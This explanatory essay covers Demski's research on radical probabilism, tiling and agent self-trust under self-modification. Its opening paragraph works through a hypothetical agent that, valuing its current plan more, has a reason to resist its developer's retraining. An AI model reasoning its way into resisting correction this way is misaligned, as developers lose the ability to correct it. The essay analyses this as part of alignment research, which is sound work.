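Suppose an agent values plan A at 60 and plan B at 50, and its developer wants to retrain it to choose B. If the agent regards the retraining as an arbitrary disruption, it expects to lose 10 by accepting. If it thinks a retrained version's preference for B would be good evidence that B is worth 70, it expects to gain 10. Radical probabilism permits either attitude. An agent with the first attitude has a reason to resist correction, but an agent that took the second attitude toward all retraining would also accept changes made by an intruder.

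If someone changes how an agent reasons, its later reasoning may not undo the damage. Proofs and observations can correct an altered belief about the world, but they may never settle a question of value. Two logical inductors can permanently assign different probabilities to an undecidable sentence, and the changed agent could likewise settle permanently on different values. It could also trust its own future reasoning just as much as the original agent did, so its self-trust would not be evidence that it was uncorrupted.

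Demski's recent work studies this problem as "tiling". *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for research partners, describes a set of properties as tiling if agents with those properties will preserve them when they modify themselves or build successors. It identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

*Understanding Trust*, his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, proves that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses whatever policy looks best by its original beliefs, without first updating them. But *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes coherent beliefs and logical omniscience, so it excludes the uncertainty that motivated logical induction. The 2026 paper replaces omniscience with a condition on a learning agent, and weakens another assumption to allow a gap whose average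 over time shrinks to zero. The gap can still be large on rare occasions. If it is 1 on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and 0 on all other days, it averages only 0.004 over the first thousand days.

The 2025 paper also treats self-modification as a separate kind of action with known effects. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) reports that a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to how real systems work, since a conversation or a hardware fault could disrupt their reasoning, as could a deliberate rewrite. Someone still has to decide which changes count as disruptions.

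### What designers can use

Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, already calculate efficiently by passing likelihoods between their parts, much as a teacher would pass virtual evidence to a system. But the dogmatic probabilist can fairly describe this as a fast way to do ordinary conditioning, so it doesn't show that engineers need radical probabilism.

*Radical Probabilism* lists tools that a mature theory should provide, including a new version of information theory and a counterpart to Bayesian networks for beliefs that change through thought. Demski had none of these tools in 2020. His 2026 research statement for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, still says only that the work would produce advice for engineering language models if it goes well. Logical induction remains impractical to run, and its guarantees don't specify when they will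 take effect, so a developer can't use them to certify a system at release.
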